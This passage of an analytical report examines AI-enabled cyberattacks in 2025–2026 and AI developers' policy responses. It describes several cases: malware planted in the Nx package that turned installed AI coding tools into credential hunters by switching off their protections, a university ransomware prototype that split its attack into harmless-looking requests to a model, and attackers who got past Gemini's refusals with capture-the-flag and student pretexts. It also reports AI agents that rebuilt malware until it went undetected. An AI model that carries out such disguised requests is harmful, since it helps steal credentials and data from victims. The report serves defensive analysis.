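QUIETVAULT did far more visible damage. In late August 2025 an attacker planted malicious code in Nx, a tool for building software. Developers were downloading Nx about four million times a week from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, according to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025). The malicious code ran as soon as a developer installed the compromised package. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* identifies this attack, which researchers named "s1ngularity", with the malware Google calls QUIETVAULT.

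The malware stole access tokens for npm and for GitHub, where developers store their code, and published them in a public GitHub repository. It also looked for AI tools that the victim had already installed. JFrog names Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. The malware tried to make these tools search the computer for more passwords and keys, so the attacker didn't need an account with an AI company. It used an option that bypassed the tools' built-in protections.

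SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined*, citing an analysis by the security firm Wiz, reported that the attack compromised more than 2,000 GitHub accounts and 7,200 repositories. About 6,700 of those repositories were private, and the attackers reached them in a later phase with leaked GitHub tokens. QUIETVAULT could steal such tokens without AI, so these totals do not show how much the AI search contributed.

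In one of the break-ins that followed, attackers went from a developer's computer to full administrator access to a cloud environment in less than 72 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). Google Cloud traced the break-in to a package infected with QUIETVAULT. It said language models helped automate the theft of credentials, but it described the AI-assisted techniques as "attempted" in the case's heading. The attackers gained administrator rights by abusing the trust between two automated systems, a weakness that did not depend on AI.

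### PROMPTLOCK was a university prototype

On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PROMPTLOCK, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. PROMPTLOCK used a language model to write the scripts that searched, stole and encrypted files. ESET found the samples on VirusTotal, a Google service where people upload suspicious files for scanning.

Researchers at New York University had written PromptLock. They had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal, and they later told iTnews that the code was theirs (*Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*). On 3 September, ESET added a note to its original post saying that the prototype "closely resembles" its samples. NYU Tandon stated in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that PromptLock was the prototype.

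Many readers mistook PROMPTLOCK for criminal malware. ESET's mistake was smaller. It considered the program a proof of concept from the start and had never seen it in an attack, but it did not know who had made it or why. Two months later, Google still listed PROMPTLOCK among the malware that "threat actors" were developing. Google labelled it experimental and a proof of concept, but did not mention the university.

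*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the prototype's design and tests. CyberScoop had compared this work with the espionage campaign, and the prototype does come closer to AI orchestration than the other families. The model surveys the computer, picks out sensitive files, chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes a ransom note that mentions what it found. After each script runs, the model checks whether the script worked and tries again if it didn't.

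Raz and colleagues tested the prototype on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. On each, they hid ten sensitive files among a few hundred harmless ones, and repeated this with ten different sets of files. They used two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. On average, the smaller model found 63 percent of the sensitive files and the larger found 69 percent. In all but one run, the models chose the one form of attack that the researchers considered right for the machine. The larger model always wrote correct encryption code, but the smaller one did so in only one of the eight runs in which its code executed successfully. In rare cases, such encryption errors could make files unrecoverable even for the attacker.

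The larger model often refused to output the contents of sensitive files and succeeded at that step in only 10 to 40 percent of runs, depending on the machine, compared with 90 to 100 percent for the smaller model. The researchers phrased each request as a legitimate task and never showed the model the whole attack, much as the operators in Anthropic's case had split up their work. They used no special technique to defeat the models' training.

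These results cover only the last part of a real attack. The researchers assumed that the malware was already on the victim's computer and could reach a model. The malware did not try to gain extra permissions, evade security software or spread to other machines, all of which ransomware gangs usually need to do. The model also ran on a separate machine with two powerful graphics processors. Even the smaller model is a 14-gigabyte file, which would be awkward to hide in malware. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* describes the model's size as a hint that PROMPTLOCK was research. Recorded Future found no confirmed case of malware that brought its own model and ran it on a victim's computer.

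### Attackers who used Gemini as an assistant

Most of Google's November report is about hackers asking Gemini for help, not malware that calls a language model. Groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea used Gemini to research targets, write deceptive emails, translate text and fix code. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that most of this use made the attackers more productive without giving them new abilities. It compared the benefit for skilled attackers to that of Metasploit, a toolkit that sceptics also brought up when Anthropic published its report.

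Some of these hackers got past Gemini's safeguards with false stories. A China-linked attacker asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities in a system it had already compromised, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be in a capture-the-flag competition, received useful help, and reused the excuse for other tasks. An Iranian group posed as students or academic authors. It also pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the group's campaign.

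Anthropic had guessed that other leading models probably behaved as Claude did. Google's report supports part of that guess, since falsely claiming to do legitimate security work also worked on Gemini. But the report describes no case in which Gemini carried out most of a break-in.

### How dangerous was the malware?

Security researchers disagreed mainly about whether to judge the malware by what it could already do or by what it might become. In *AI Autopsy* (O'Flaherty, 2025), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said that most of it was experimental but "a step forward from hypothetical", and that it would soon be practical. Tony Gee, a consultant at 3B Data Security, called the discoveries "pretty minor" and said companies should worry first about criminals who phone a help desk and ask for a new password.

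Gee cited the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who argued that PROMPTFLUX has no built-in way to evade antivirus software and relies on Gemini for methods that Gemini cannot supply. This is a good objection to the version that requests evasion methods. It is weaker against the version that rewrites itself, because a model can change the text of a program without any information about how antivirus software works.

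Whether such rewriting helps depends on how defenders look for malware. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, warned that tools that search for known code may struggle to keep up (Woollacott, *Google says you shouldn't worry about AI malware*). Tools that watch behaviour have an easier task, because a program that copies every document on a computer still does so after its code is rewritten. David Sancho of Trend Micro told O'Flaherty that these malware families were not much harder to detect than others. O'Flaherty also reported that more than a third of leading scanners recognised PROMPTLOCK and more than half recognised QUIETVAULT, but a large share may still have missed each one.

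For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on Palo Alto Networks customers' computers. None of the 12 needed a new method of detection. But the customer records end in June 2025, before Ukraine reported LAMEHUG and the attack on Nx took place. Unit 42 also doesn't describe any of the 12 as calling a model while running. Seven were versions of ransomware that AI had probably helped to write, and others used AI as a lure. The study is good evidence that "AI malware" in public collections is mostly experiments, tests and branding, but it provides little information about PROMPTSTEAL or QUIETVAULT.

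Unit 42 examined three similar malware programs that contact OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it described their AI features as "illusory". It also found a dropper that sends a model information about the computer and prompts it to decide whether to go ahead with the infection. This is a real decision that an attacker might want to delegate, since malware often tries to avoid running on researchers' test machines.

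### Connections and keys

Calling a model creates weaknesses that conventional malware does not have, because the program needs a working connection to the model, which can expose it. Sancho noted that a request to Gemini would stand out on a network where nobody uses Gemini. The request would be harder to notice in a company whose staff use Gemini all day, so this weakness will shrink as AI tools spread. Raz and colleagues suggest that organisations allow connections only to approved AI providers. This would have stopped a program that relied on Hugging Face if the organisation had no use for that site, but it would not have stopped QUIETVAULT from using a tool the company had approved.

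The stored keys and requests are another weakness. Malware of this kind may hide its commands from antivirus software, but it has to carry a plain-language description of the task. *LABScon25 Replay* describes how the SentinelLABS researchers Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro searched a year of VirusTotal uploads for keys and found over 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different ones. Most of the files were harmless programs whose developers had left keys in by accident, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. By also looking for suspicious requests, the researchers found previously unnoticed malware, including MalTerminal, possibly the oldest known example of the type.

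A provider can also cancel a key, and every copy of the malware that depends on it then stops getting replies. Sancho considered the approach weak for this reason and pointed out that Google had already disabled the keys. However, he described all the samples as calling Gemini, and most of them did not. Google could cut off PROMPTFLUX, which used its service, but not PROMPTSTEAL, which used Qwen on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could cancel the stolen tokens, but APT28 could steal others or download Qwen and run it on its own server. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The Evolving Threat Landscape* predicts that attackers will move the model to their own servers, which would remove the provider's key from the malware.

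QUIETVAULT's requests came from the victim's computer, through a tool the victim had installed, so to the provider they would look like a genuine customer's. Cancelling that customer's access would stop the search but also punish the victim. The provider would do better to look for the same unusual request from many customers at once, or to make its tool's protections harder to switch off.

### Beyond the reach of a developer's thresholds

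The capability thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind govern what each company does with its own models. If all three had adopted stricter cyber thresholds in the summer of 2025, PROMPTSTEAL would still have received its commands from Qwen. Monitoring, account bans and misuse classifiers are similarly limited, because they work only where the developer, or someone who cooperates with it, runs the model.

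OpenAI's position is more complicated because it also releases open-weight models, including the two in the New York University experiment. It can test such a model against its thresholds before release and withhold it, but once people have downloaded the model, OpenAI can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. The main remaining protection is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which stays in the downloaded file. That training obstructed the prototype when it ran on gpt-oss-120b, but an attacker who meets too many refusals can switch to another model, as the results for gpt-oss-20b show.

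Raz and colleagues chose open-weight models partly because they expected commercial providers to block ransomware-related requests and suspend the account or cancel the key. Billy Leonard, a technical lead at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said safeguards had already driven many attackers from mainstream services to AI tools sold in the criminal underground. Tighter safeguards on Claude or Gemini may therefore move some misuse elsewhere without preventing it, although attackers who move may have to use a weaker model.

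A weaker model was good enough for PROMPTSTEAL. Writing commands to copy documents takes far less capability than a threshold such as OpenAI's High level describes. Even if Alibaba had adopted and strictly enforced that threshold, this use of Qwen would have given it no reason to withhold the model. The malware of 2025 therefore gave developers more reason to monitor use and cancel keys quickly than to rewrite their thresholds.

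## Did later threat reports show that the 2025 cases were typical?

The espionage campaign was an early example of a method that other attackers soon used. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and the security company CrowdStrike all described attacks in which AI agents did much of the work. The attackers ranged from Russian spies to a lone activist. But such attacks were still unusual among the misuse that Anthropic caught, and nobody has published a sound estimate of how common they are among all cyberattacks.

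### A year of banned accounts

The largest published sample consists of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They summarised each user's activity, identified the attack methods, and matched these to ATT&CK, the MITRE catalogue that also lists the espionage campaign. They recorded 13,873 observed actions, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, or broader aims, such as getting into a network or stealing data.

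Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare their attacks. About 67 percent of the accounts used it to develop malware, and about 65 percent used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, or moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Claude did this in the espionage campaign, so the campaign was far from typical by this measure.

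Over the year, attackers' use of Claude shifted somewhat towards work inside networks they had already entered. Requests related to phishing fell by 8.6 percent from the first half to the second, while account discovery (finding out what user accounts a system has) rose by 8.9 percent.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up ratings for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. It measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

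The *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches by the American telecoms company Verizon, used 11 months of the same Anthropic data, covering 793 attackers. Fewer than 1 percent of them had a high or critical risk rating. If both analyses used the same scale, nearly all of the increase came from medium-risk accounts replacing low-risk ones.

Anthropic also worked on its detection twice during the study, in August 2025, near the midpoint, and after the espionage campaign. Better detectors for automated intrusions would have found more high-scoring accounts in the second half even if attackers had not changed their behaviour. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they do not estimate how much. They give more weight to the shift towards work inside victims' networks, although better detection could also explain part of that shift.

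Anthropic chose these 832 banned accounts because it had enough detail to classify them, so they are not a cross-section of all banned accounts either. It did not publish the total number of bans. A user who runs a long operation through Claude leaves more detail than someone who asks for one malicious script, so the sample probably over-represents more serious attackers. Anthropic also counts each account as one "actor", although the espionage group alone had used many accounts.

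### Orchestration or skill?

Guru and colleagues also claim that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. They use "orchestration" to mean building software around a model so that it can carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) found that an attacker's skill was a poor guide to risk. Anthropic removed the skill rating from the risk score to avoid comparing skill partly with itself. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in risk. The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally poor guide, with a correlation of 0.27. That number varied little with skill, from an average of about 16 for the least skilled attackers to about 20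 for the most skilled.

Guru and colleagues base their case for orchestration mainly on the espionage group, which received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many, and several low-risk ones used more. The researchers conclude that the group stood out because of how it linked its techniques together. This is plausible, but ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, and they report no orchestration rating for the other accounts. The study therefore shows that skill is a poor guide to risk, but it doesn't establish that orchestration is a better one.

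Of the behaviors measured, lateral movement was the strongest sign of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Part of this gap may arise because the score counts impact, and someone moving through a victim's network is already having an impact.

Skill and orchestration are also hard to separate. Klein said in November 2025 that building the framework was the hardest part of the espionage group's system, so in that case orchestration itself required skill. Unskilled attackers can use orchestration only if they can get a framework without building it, and by September 2026 Anthropic reported that they could.

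### The method spreads

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic wrote that the operating model of the November 2025 case had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". In the cyber cases, those classes were suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, and politically motivated individuals. Some had built their own frameworks, while others used public ones such as PentAGI.

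The main espionage case is GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking operation that Anthropic considers consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. It targeted Ukrainian and other European governments, diplomats and drone manufacturers. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if one did, changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. This goes further than PROMPTFLUX, unfinished malware from 2025 that tried to use Gemini to rewrite its own code, because GTG-20006 tested each new version against real defences before using it.

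The group exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and took more than 300,000 national identity records. Anthropic wrote that the human operator mainly stepped in to refine the automated workflows, but elsewhere in the report cited GTG-20006 as an example of a person making every targeting decision. Both descriptions can be true, since people and Claude had divided the work in much the same way in the 2025 campaign. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft had described the group's method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi, which gives the case some outside support.

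The criminal case, GTG-50014, involves several operators whom Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That operator then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours. Anthropic said AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in that operation but did not explain how it measured that share, just as it had not explained the 80 to 90 percent figure in 2025.

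All the cyber cases in the report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and pointed to their safeguards. These may well have helped, but Anthropic had also restricted access to Mythos while it studied the model's hacking abilities, so attackers had fewer chances to misuse it. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. The attacks therefore show what people could do with models less capable than Anthropic's best.

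The report is good evidence that the method had spread, but poor evidence of how common it was. The statement about "every class" would be true even if each class had only one case. Anthropic wrote that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. Threat-intelligence teams usually choose cases this way because their readers want to know about new dangers. People who read only these reports will learn about each new method soon after it appears, but will rarely hear about the many attackers who keep using older ones.

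The most autonomous attacks did not always do the most damage. Anthropic noted that people had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. Automation let attackers work faster and attack more targets, but the damage also depended on which targets they chose and what they found.

### Beyond Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic guessed that other leading models would behave much as Claude had. Google's reports were the obvious place to check this, and they changed considerably within three months.

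In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reviewed the last quarter of 2025. State-backed groups were using Gemini for research, phishing and coding, but Google had not seen any of them gain "breakthrough capabilities". It had noticed growing interest in AI agents. One Chinese group, APT31, claimed to be trying out a security tool and had Gemini analyse vulnerabilities in specific American targets. But Google had not yet seen evidence of attackers using agentic AI in the wild.

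Anthropic had published such a case three months earlier. The two companies did not necessarily disagree, because each was describing what its own investigators had seen. A developer has detailed records of how attackers use its own service, but it usually has little or no information about how they use a competitor's. An attacker who switches from Claude to Gemini, or to a downloaded model, stops appearing in Anthropic's records and may never appear in another company's.

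By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing the "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers. A suspected Chinese group had used two agentic hacking tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. A North Korean group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them.

Google also reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale against a popular system administration tool. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login, so an attacker still needed a valid password. Google worked with the vendor to fix the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

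Google concluded with high confidence that a language model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both common in text from such models. It did not think the model was Gemini and did not name another. AI's role is difficult to recognise, since a more careful criminal could have deleted the comments, leaving Google with much less reason to suspect AI.

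Malware that calls a language model developed more slowly. Google's February report described HONESTCUE, which uses Gemini to write the code that downloads its next stage. Google judged it a proof of concept, probably made by one person or a small group. Google's May report described new features of PROMPTSPY, an Android program that ESET had discovered. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini replies with the next place to tap or swipe. Gemini therefore decides more than Qwen did in the 2025 malware PROMPTSTEAL, which used Qwen only to write commands for tasks the attackers had already chosen. Google did not say how many victims PROMPTSPY had, and it found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

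The phrase "industrial-scale" is strong for this evidence, since Google published no count of attackers or attacks. Google also wrote in the same report that attackers most often use language models for research and troubleshooting, as everyone else does.

Stronger evidence from outside Anthropic came in the autumn. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) summarises findings from Google, its incident-response firm Mandiant, and CrowdStrike. In break-ins from late August onwards, Google and Mandiant found agentic tools moving through networks, exploiting databases and preparing data for theft. CrowdStrike described an 11-day campaign in October that targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. A human operator supervised AI agents that worked on several targets at once. The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company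 DeepSeek and on a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

This campaign is the closest published parallel to the 2025 espionage campaign. The evidence for it does not come from Anthropic's records, and it is not known to have used Anthropic's model. Its success rate was also low. CrowdStrike confirmed follow-on activity at nine organisations, fewer than 5 percent of the targets. The company linked the campaign to China but did not establish a connection with Chinese intelligence.

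### How large a share of attacks involve AI?

Data from victims could in principle avoid the selection problem, because investigators record a break-in whether or not AI played a part. Verizon has the largest such collection, and its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) counts more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, using data from almost 100 contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms.

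Verizon's section on attackers' use of AI doesn't give the number of these breaches that involved AI, and Verizon asks whether a victim would notice. A stolen password works the same way whether a person or a model enters it, and an AI-written phishing email may look like any other. Verizon used Anthropic's data because a developer can see uses of AI that victims cannot. But Anthropic usually cannot see whether an attack succeeded, and nobody has matched its accounts with the breaches in Verizon's collection.

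Verizon found that 31 percent of breaches began with the exploitation of a software vulnerability, with or without AI. This figure has been mistaken for the share of breaches that involved AI. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), described this exploitation as happening "in an AI world". Three days later, ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, attributed 31 percent of breaches to AI-assisted attacks in the headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026).

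Security companies that respond to break-ins have made broader claims. Palo Alto Networks wrote in its *Incident Response Report* (2026) that attackers had moved from experimenting with AI to using it routinely in 2025. It called AI a "massive friction reducer" but not an "easy button". According to Palmer's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike reported in February 2026 that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year. In September it was tracking 26 "agentic adversaries" over 30 days, according to Nicole's *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (2026).

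CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, went further in a television interview broadcast on 2 December, saying that almost half of the attacks the company had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). This is the nearest thing to a published figure for the share of attacks that involve AI, and CrowdStrike is well placed to produce one because it monitors its customers' networks. But Thoelcke's account of the interview doesn't define "AI-assisted" or explain how the company recognised AI. The term could cover anything from a translated email to an attack run by agents. CrowdStrike also sells protection against these attacks, and Kurtz was speaking on a programme for investors.

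Even a reliable share would not show how much difference AI made. ShinyHunters was known for large-scale data theft, and its affiliates might have stolen data from many of the same companies without Claude, though more slowly. Anthropic wrote that the attackers it described ran campaigns that would previously have needed whole teams. That is an informed judgement, but there is no comparable group of attackers working without AI to check it against.

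Phishing made up 44 percent of the methods of initial access for which attackers in the Anthropic sample sought help. Verizon found that phishing's share of breaches had barely moved in several years, and suggested that AI might not be raising its success rate. This is rough but useful evidence against the most alarming claims, since phishing's share should have grown if AI had made it much more effective. However, the share could also have stayed stable while phishing increased, if other kinds of attack grew just as fast.

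Verizon also examined whether AI gave attackers access to unusual methods. For the typical AI-assisted technique in the sample, MITRE already listed 55 malicious programs or hacking tools that did the same thing. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. This fits the 2025 campaign, which also relied on familiar methods. But Verizon could identify only techniques already in MITRE's catalogue, so it would have missed anything entirely new, including the orchestration that Anthropic considers most important.

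The dates of the data limit all of these comparisons. According to Verizon's web page, the 2026 report covers incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. It therefore stops just before Google and Anthropic published their November 2025 reports, and it includes no attacks from 2026. On Verizon's usual schedule, the next edition will cover incidents through the end of October 2026.

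## What did Anthropic change, and what did it leave unchanged?

Anthropic responded to the espionage campaign by changing how it looked for attackers. In its November 2025 report, it wrote that it had banned the accounts, improved its classifiers for hacking and begun "prototyping proactive early detection systems for autonomous cyber attacks". It was also developing ways to investigate and limit large, distributed hacking operations. It had used the case to inform its "cyber harm policy frameworks", but did not name any policy it had changed.

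An attack clearly prompted these measures, but Anthropic opened its announcement of the campaign with its own tests. It said it had recently argued that AI had become useful to both attackers and defenders, based on "systematic evaluations showing cyber capabilities doubling in six months" and on the real attacks it had been tracking. It presented the campaign as something it had predicted, surprising only in its speed and scale. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't identify the tests or explain what had doubled. If its account is right, Anthropic knew from the tests that the danger was close, but the campaign showed that a determined group could avoid detection for long enough to launch its attacks.

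### Comparing requests over time

The campaign still influenced Anthropic's plans in 2026. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of dated goals, Anthropic (2026) aims to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human help. To explain this goal, the company writes, "We have already seen coordinated, sophisticated efforts to misuse our systems for espionage." It says that blocking individual outputs cannot stop such efforts because the evidence lies in patterns across many users. The work will start with suspected cyberattacks on some of its products.

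Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as public goals, not hard commitments. In May 2026 it moved the target date for one security project from that month to September.

Anthropic can compare requests over days or weeks only if it keeps them, but some customers use Claude on the condition that Anthropic stores nothing. In March 2026 Anthropic finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. By August it was moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a guide for security professionals. One reason was that a hacking campaign may consist of requests that each look harmless. Anthropic had also seen attackers take over a customer's account or key and use Claude against that customer, and it had caught several of them only by looking across many requests.

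Real attacks therefore explain part of this change, although the guide does not mention the 2025 campaign specifically. The change is a drawback for customers who chose Anthropic because it would not keep their data, and the guide's author expects some heavily regulated ones to leave.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy drops cyber operations

By contrast, Anthropic dropped its entry on cyber operations when it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, three months after publishing the espionage case. The entry had been on a list of capabilities that "require significant investigation" since October 2024, when *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of that year's version, highlighted the phrase. The investigation never produced a threshold for cyber operations.

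Competition between developers was the main reason for the rewrite. Earlier versions had committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its models acceptable, whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argued that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, the world could end up less safe. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the danger from all its publicly deployed models.

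In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the policy does not explain why cyber operations were removed. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think such attacks are unlikely to be catastrophic. Anthropic had never set a threshold for cyber operations, but removing the entry ended the modest promises attached to it, including a promise to consider restricting access to models with advanced hacking abilities.

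Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, has four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training in making chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage;
- the ability to stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind;
- misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems with enough access and skill to commit disastrous sabotage if they pursued the wrong goals;
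- automation of research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

The misalignment threshold could apply to a model that breaks into computers on its own initiative, but not to a person who uses a model to do so. The research threshold mentions weapons development, which might include cyberweapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. A repeat of the 2025 campaign would probably fall under none of the four thresholds. Anthropic's update log for the policy also lists no cyber changes in versions 3.1 to 3.3. In September, Anthropic still linked to version 3.4 in the system card for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

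Another Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, does have tiers for judging models' capabilities, including in "cyber offense". Anthropic released it in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53, a law in force since 1 January 2026 that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary statement of best practice, which might go beyond what regulators require. But the policy omits cyber misuse, so it now goes less far on that risk than the framework required by law.

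In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that each of its members had published a framework identifying advanced cyber threats as a key risk. From the end of that month, the statement was true of Anthropic only if the compliance framework counts.

### The case for leaving it out

The closest thing to a stated reason is in an appendix to the February 2026 Risk Report, where Anthropic explains how it chose the dangers that the policy covers. It wanted to concentrate on a few instead of "spreading ourselves thin trying to analyze a much larger number". It looked for threats that are both likely and potentially very damaging, that AI clearly makes worse, and that still seem plausible given history. It also considered how hard it would be to get early warning, since prevention matters more when there may be no warning.

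In the appendix, Anthropic mentions cyberattacks only as a subject of its other research. Its threat-intelligence staff monitor them so that the company can "develop the relevant cyberdefence capabilities". Anthropic does not say which criterion cyber misuse failed to meet.

It is fairly easy to reconstruct an argument for catching attackers rather than fixing in advance the level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous. The policy reserves the word "catastrophic" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and no cyberattack so far has come close to that. The 2025 campaign relied on familiar techniques, so it was hard to isolate what AI had added. Small cyberattacks also happen all the time, and a developer can see some of them in its own records, which gives it plenty of warning.

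The appeal to history is the weakest part of Anthropic's case for leaving cyber misuse out of the policy. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been relatively rare or less damaging in the past, "unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change historical patterns". The model it announced in April 2026 looked very much like such a reason, but Anthropic has since revised the policy three times without adding cyber misuse.

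### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws on its own better than all but the most skilled human researchers. *Claude Mythos Preview & Project Glasswing* (paath.pages.dev), using Anthropic's figures, reports that the model scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6, then only two months old, scored 66.6 percent.

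Anthropic gave the members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that includes Amazon Web Services, access to the model instead of putting it on general sale. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not releasing commercially.

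Anthropic said it delayed the release because of the model's ability, which it knew from its own testing. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic wrote that before releasing models of this class, it needed safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and that it would first refine them on an Opus model that posed less risk. The passage contains nothing about the espionage campaign or any other attack. Willison considered the risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

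Anthropic tested a model, decided that its hacking ability made general release too dangerous, and held it back, much as a safety framework might have required. But Anthropic had never written down what level of ability would lead to this decision, or what the company would have to achieve before reversing the decision. In February it had dropped its promise to consider tiered access for models with advanced cyber capabilities, yet in April it introduced tiered access.

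The less capable model used for the trial was Opus 4.7, the first Claude model with automated blocks on prohibited and high-risk hacking requests, according to paath.pages.dev. Anthropic had described the classifiers it improved in November 2025 as a way to "flag malicious activity". Blocking goes further than flagging, because it stops the request itself rather than helping investigators find an attacker who is already at work. Anthropic introduced the blocks to prepare for more capable models, although they would also have been useful against the attackers of 2025.

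The restrictions on access to Mythos Preview did not fully work. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label training data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. According to ai.rud.is, they could access the model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and reported that the contractors had not reached the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's September threat report describes criminals who tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model. They had a harder task than the contractors, who already worked for Anthropic's suppliers.

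### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026, two months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released its successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. The two models have the same weights but, according to the Anthropic system card, differ in their safeguards against cyber and biological misuse.

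Anthropic (2026) attributed the split to "the powerful capabilities of this model". In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, it added that without safeguards, Fable's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". Both reasons concern what the model can do. Anthropic also had evidence about real attackers from the study of 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues had published six days earlier, but it did not base the decision on that evidence. The attackers in the study had used weaker models.

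When Fable's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in its place. The user may still get help, but only the help that Opus 4.8 can and will give. In a later post, Anthropic set out four categories of request that the classifiers try to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, taking stolen data out of its owner's systems | Blocked |
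| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploiting flaws, moving from one computer to another, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Blocked for now |
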